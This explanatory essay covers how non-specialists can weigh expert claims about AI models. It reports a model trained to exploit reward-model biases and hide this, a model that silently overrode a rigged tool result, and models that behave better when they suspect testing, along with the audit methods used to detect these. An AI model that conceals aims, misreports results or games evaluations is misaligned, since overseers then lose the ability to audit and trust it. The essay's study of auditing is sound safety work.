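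The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time might have prevented some disagreements, since 17 percent came from misreading a proposal and 9 percent from not knowing about earlier work. However, rereading wouldn't resolve the 23 percent that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21 percent that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

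The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

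Models do much better when the answer comes from an experiment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the 95% interval on its advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared methods for reducing failures such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods from AI agents beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise them.

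A team can therefore use a model as its specialist for some tasks with a measurable result, after testing the model as it would test a person. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects human researchers to keep choosing the metrics and interpreting surprising results for now.

### Searching for a planted aim

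The model that put chocolate into every recipe comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether specialists could find its planted aim. They first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The biases included favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

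Four teams searched for the model's aim without knowing what it was. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

This comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, but later work suggests that the data did. Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave automated auditors a sparse autoencoder, and the auditors succeeded only when its training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the autoencoder could reveal an aim that no document describes.

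The natural language autoencoder was trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents, and auditors using it sometimes found the aim without access to the model's training data. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already found, such as adding chocolate, to the idea of exploiting a reward model. It didn't help them find significantly more odd habits. The tool began as a copy of the model under audit, as Fornasiere and colleagues' oracles did, so a specialist should ask whether it could share the model's blind spots.

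Auditors who could search only the early training text, which included the invented documents, did better than auditors who could search all the data. The second group assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. Human specialists could make the same mistake.

All four teams examined the same model, so three successes out of four isn't a detection rate. The result also doesn't show how often a team would report a hidden aim in a harmless model.

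### Splitting one explanation between a layperson and a specialist

In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The natural language autoencoder's sentences suggested that the model had worked out 491 for itself before calling the tool. At the point where it gave its answer, they also referred to deception. Lay people and specialists can check different parts of this account:

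| Statement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491 | A lay rater, from the transcript |
| The model didn't mention the conflict | A lay rater, from the transcript |
| The autoencoder's sentences refer to deception | A lay rater, from the sentences |
| The model had already worked out 491 | A specialist, using a second method |
| The model planned to deceive the user | Nobody directly, though a specialist can test what a plan would predict |

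For the fourth statement, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an answer. The graphs showed that features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool call and outweighed the tool's result. The references to deception appeared only at the answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. This reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the researchers' tool would have detected an earlier plan.

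Lay raters can reduce the specialist's work by marking false statements about the transcript. In the researchers' tests, statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than specific details. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the tool identified the subject correctly but falsely reported a mention of a particular chronicle. Statements that recurred at several nearby points in the text were also more likely to be true, though this repetition is weaker evidence than independent agreement because nearby activations have much in common. The researchers use these patterns as a rough guide to whether the statements they can't check are true.

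### Testing a measure without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also wanted to know whether their tool could detect evaluation awareness, meaning that a model suspects it is in a test. Some models behave better in tests than in real use, and they don't always mention their suspicion. Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the tool's readings moved the same way:

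1. **Compare tests with real use.** The tool flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.
2. **Alter the activations.** Steering the model toward its internal pattern for "this is a test" raised the readings in all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered them.
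3. **Make the tests more realistic.** After a model rewrote the prompts to resemble ordinary requests, readings were equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

A lay rater could help with the scoring. Two of the researchers graded 186 of the tool's explanations for signs of test awareness and agreed with an automated grader 97 percent of the time. A lay rater would need a clear definition of test awareness, because an explanation that mentions a safety evaluation counts, but one that mentions an exam-style question doesn't, since it describes the format.

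A specialist has to judge whether the three results show awareness. Rewriting a test to be more realistic probably makes the model less suspicious, but it also changes the wording, so a tool that only reacted to test-like wording would give lower readings too. This objection applies less to steering, but the tool may just be detecting the pattern that steering adds. The three results are more convincing together because a rival explanation has to account for all of them.

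In a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the tool also detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points in a long response. They therefore use the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

### What a layperson can check about an expert

A manager who can't follow these arguments still has to decide whose conclusion to accept. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Besides credentials, he discusses several kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

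| Evidence | What to ask a specialist in AI models | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | How often did your predictions match the experiment? | The experiments may have been easy |
| Interests | Who pays you, and which verdict would they prefer? | An expert with an interest can still be right |
| Independent agreement | Who reached this view with other data or another method? | Experts often share training and tools |
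| Answers to critics | What is the best objection, and what would settle it? | A fluent answer can be wrong |

An expert's track record is the most useful evidence, because a layperson can sometimes check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. In Goldman's example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. Similarly, a specialist could predict that switching off a feature will reduce a model's rate of false statements by at least ten percentage points. An engineer runs the test, lay raters count the false statements, and the manager compares the result with the prediction. The specialist should write the prediction down before the test, and the manager should ask to see failed predictions as well as successful ones.

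Conflicts of interest matter in this field because developers do much of the research on their own models. Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder, tested it on Claude and reported that it worked. It also released the training code and versions of the tool for open models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but not to check the results on Claude.

Agreement between experts adds little evidence if one is repeating the other. Goldman compares this to a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting the followers adds nothing. Even experts who form their views separately can share a mistake, as Dooskin's A/B practitioners did. A manager should therefore give more weight to two specialists who used different methods than to five who read the same output.

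Laypeople have the most trouble judging how well an expert answers critics, because skill in argument can look like knowledge. It helps to ask about one specific objection. Someone relying on an activation oracle, for instance, should be able to explain how they know it hasn't missed a quirk in the model it was built from. A manager can verify an answer like "We tried an oracle built from a different model," but not one like "That isn't a concern in practice."

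### When to escalate, and to whom

A team should send a claim to a specialist if any of the following applies:

- Lay raters have failed a pilot on claims of this kind.
- The evidence consists of activations, code or an experimental design.
- The results fit two explanations that would lead the team to act differently.
- A mistake would be costly, and nobody has checked that the pieces of evidence together support the claim.

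For an important claim, two specialists should give separate written verdicts before they discuss it. Each lists the rival explanations they considered and the result that would change their mind. If they disagree, they look for an experiment whose result they predict differently, and an engineer runs it.

Goldfarb and colleagues handle reasonable disagreements about news coverage differently. They refer the case to a larger group of experts and, if that group can't agree, take a majority vote. A vote makes sense when the standard is partly a matter of judgment, such as what counts as neutral. But a vote on whether a feature causes false statements only records what experts believe. If no feasible experiment can separate the explanations, the team should report the claim as unresolved.

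### Testing the expert on planted cases

Forum AI's candidates have to work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases before joining a panel. A team can test its own specialist with a set of reports about small models, some sound and some with a planted fault. One report might lack a control, another might use a label that fits only one dataset, and a third might describe a model with a planted aim as having no problems. The faults should be new to the specialist, because someone who recognises a published example doesn't have to find the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their automated auditor partly because it had no information about the original audit.

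Suppose a specialist reviews 40 reports, 20 of them faulty, using the same tools and time as in the real work. The specialist rejects 16 of the faulty reports (80%) and 6 of the sound ones (30%). With so few reports, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 58% to 92% for faults caught and 15% to 52% for false alarms.

If one in ten real reports is faulty, 100 reports would give these results on average:

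| | Specialist rejects | Specialist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty reports | 8 | 2 |
| 90 sound reports | 27 | 63 |

Only 8 of the 35 rejected reports (23 percent) would be faulty, compared with 2 of the 65 accepted reports (about 3 percent). This specialist is useful for deciding which reports need another experiment, but a rejection shouldn't be treated as final.

A rejection should count as a success only if the specialist identifies the planted fault, because a suspicious reviewer could reject many faulty reports for the wrong reasons. The team should also give the same reports to a few capable people outside the field. If they do equally well, the job may not need a specialist.

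For hidden aims, the set should include harmless models and aims introduced at different stages of training, so that a specialist who always looks in the same place will miss some. After each round, the team reveals the answers and explains every fault. This gives specialists feedback they rarely get from real audits, where a missed aim may stay hidden.
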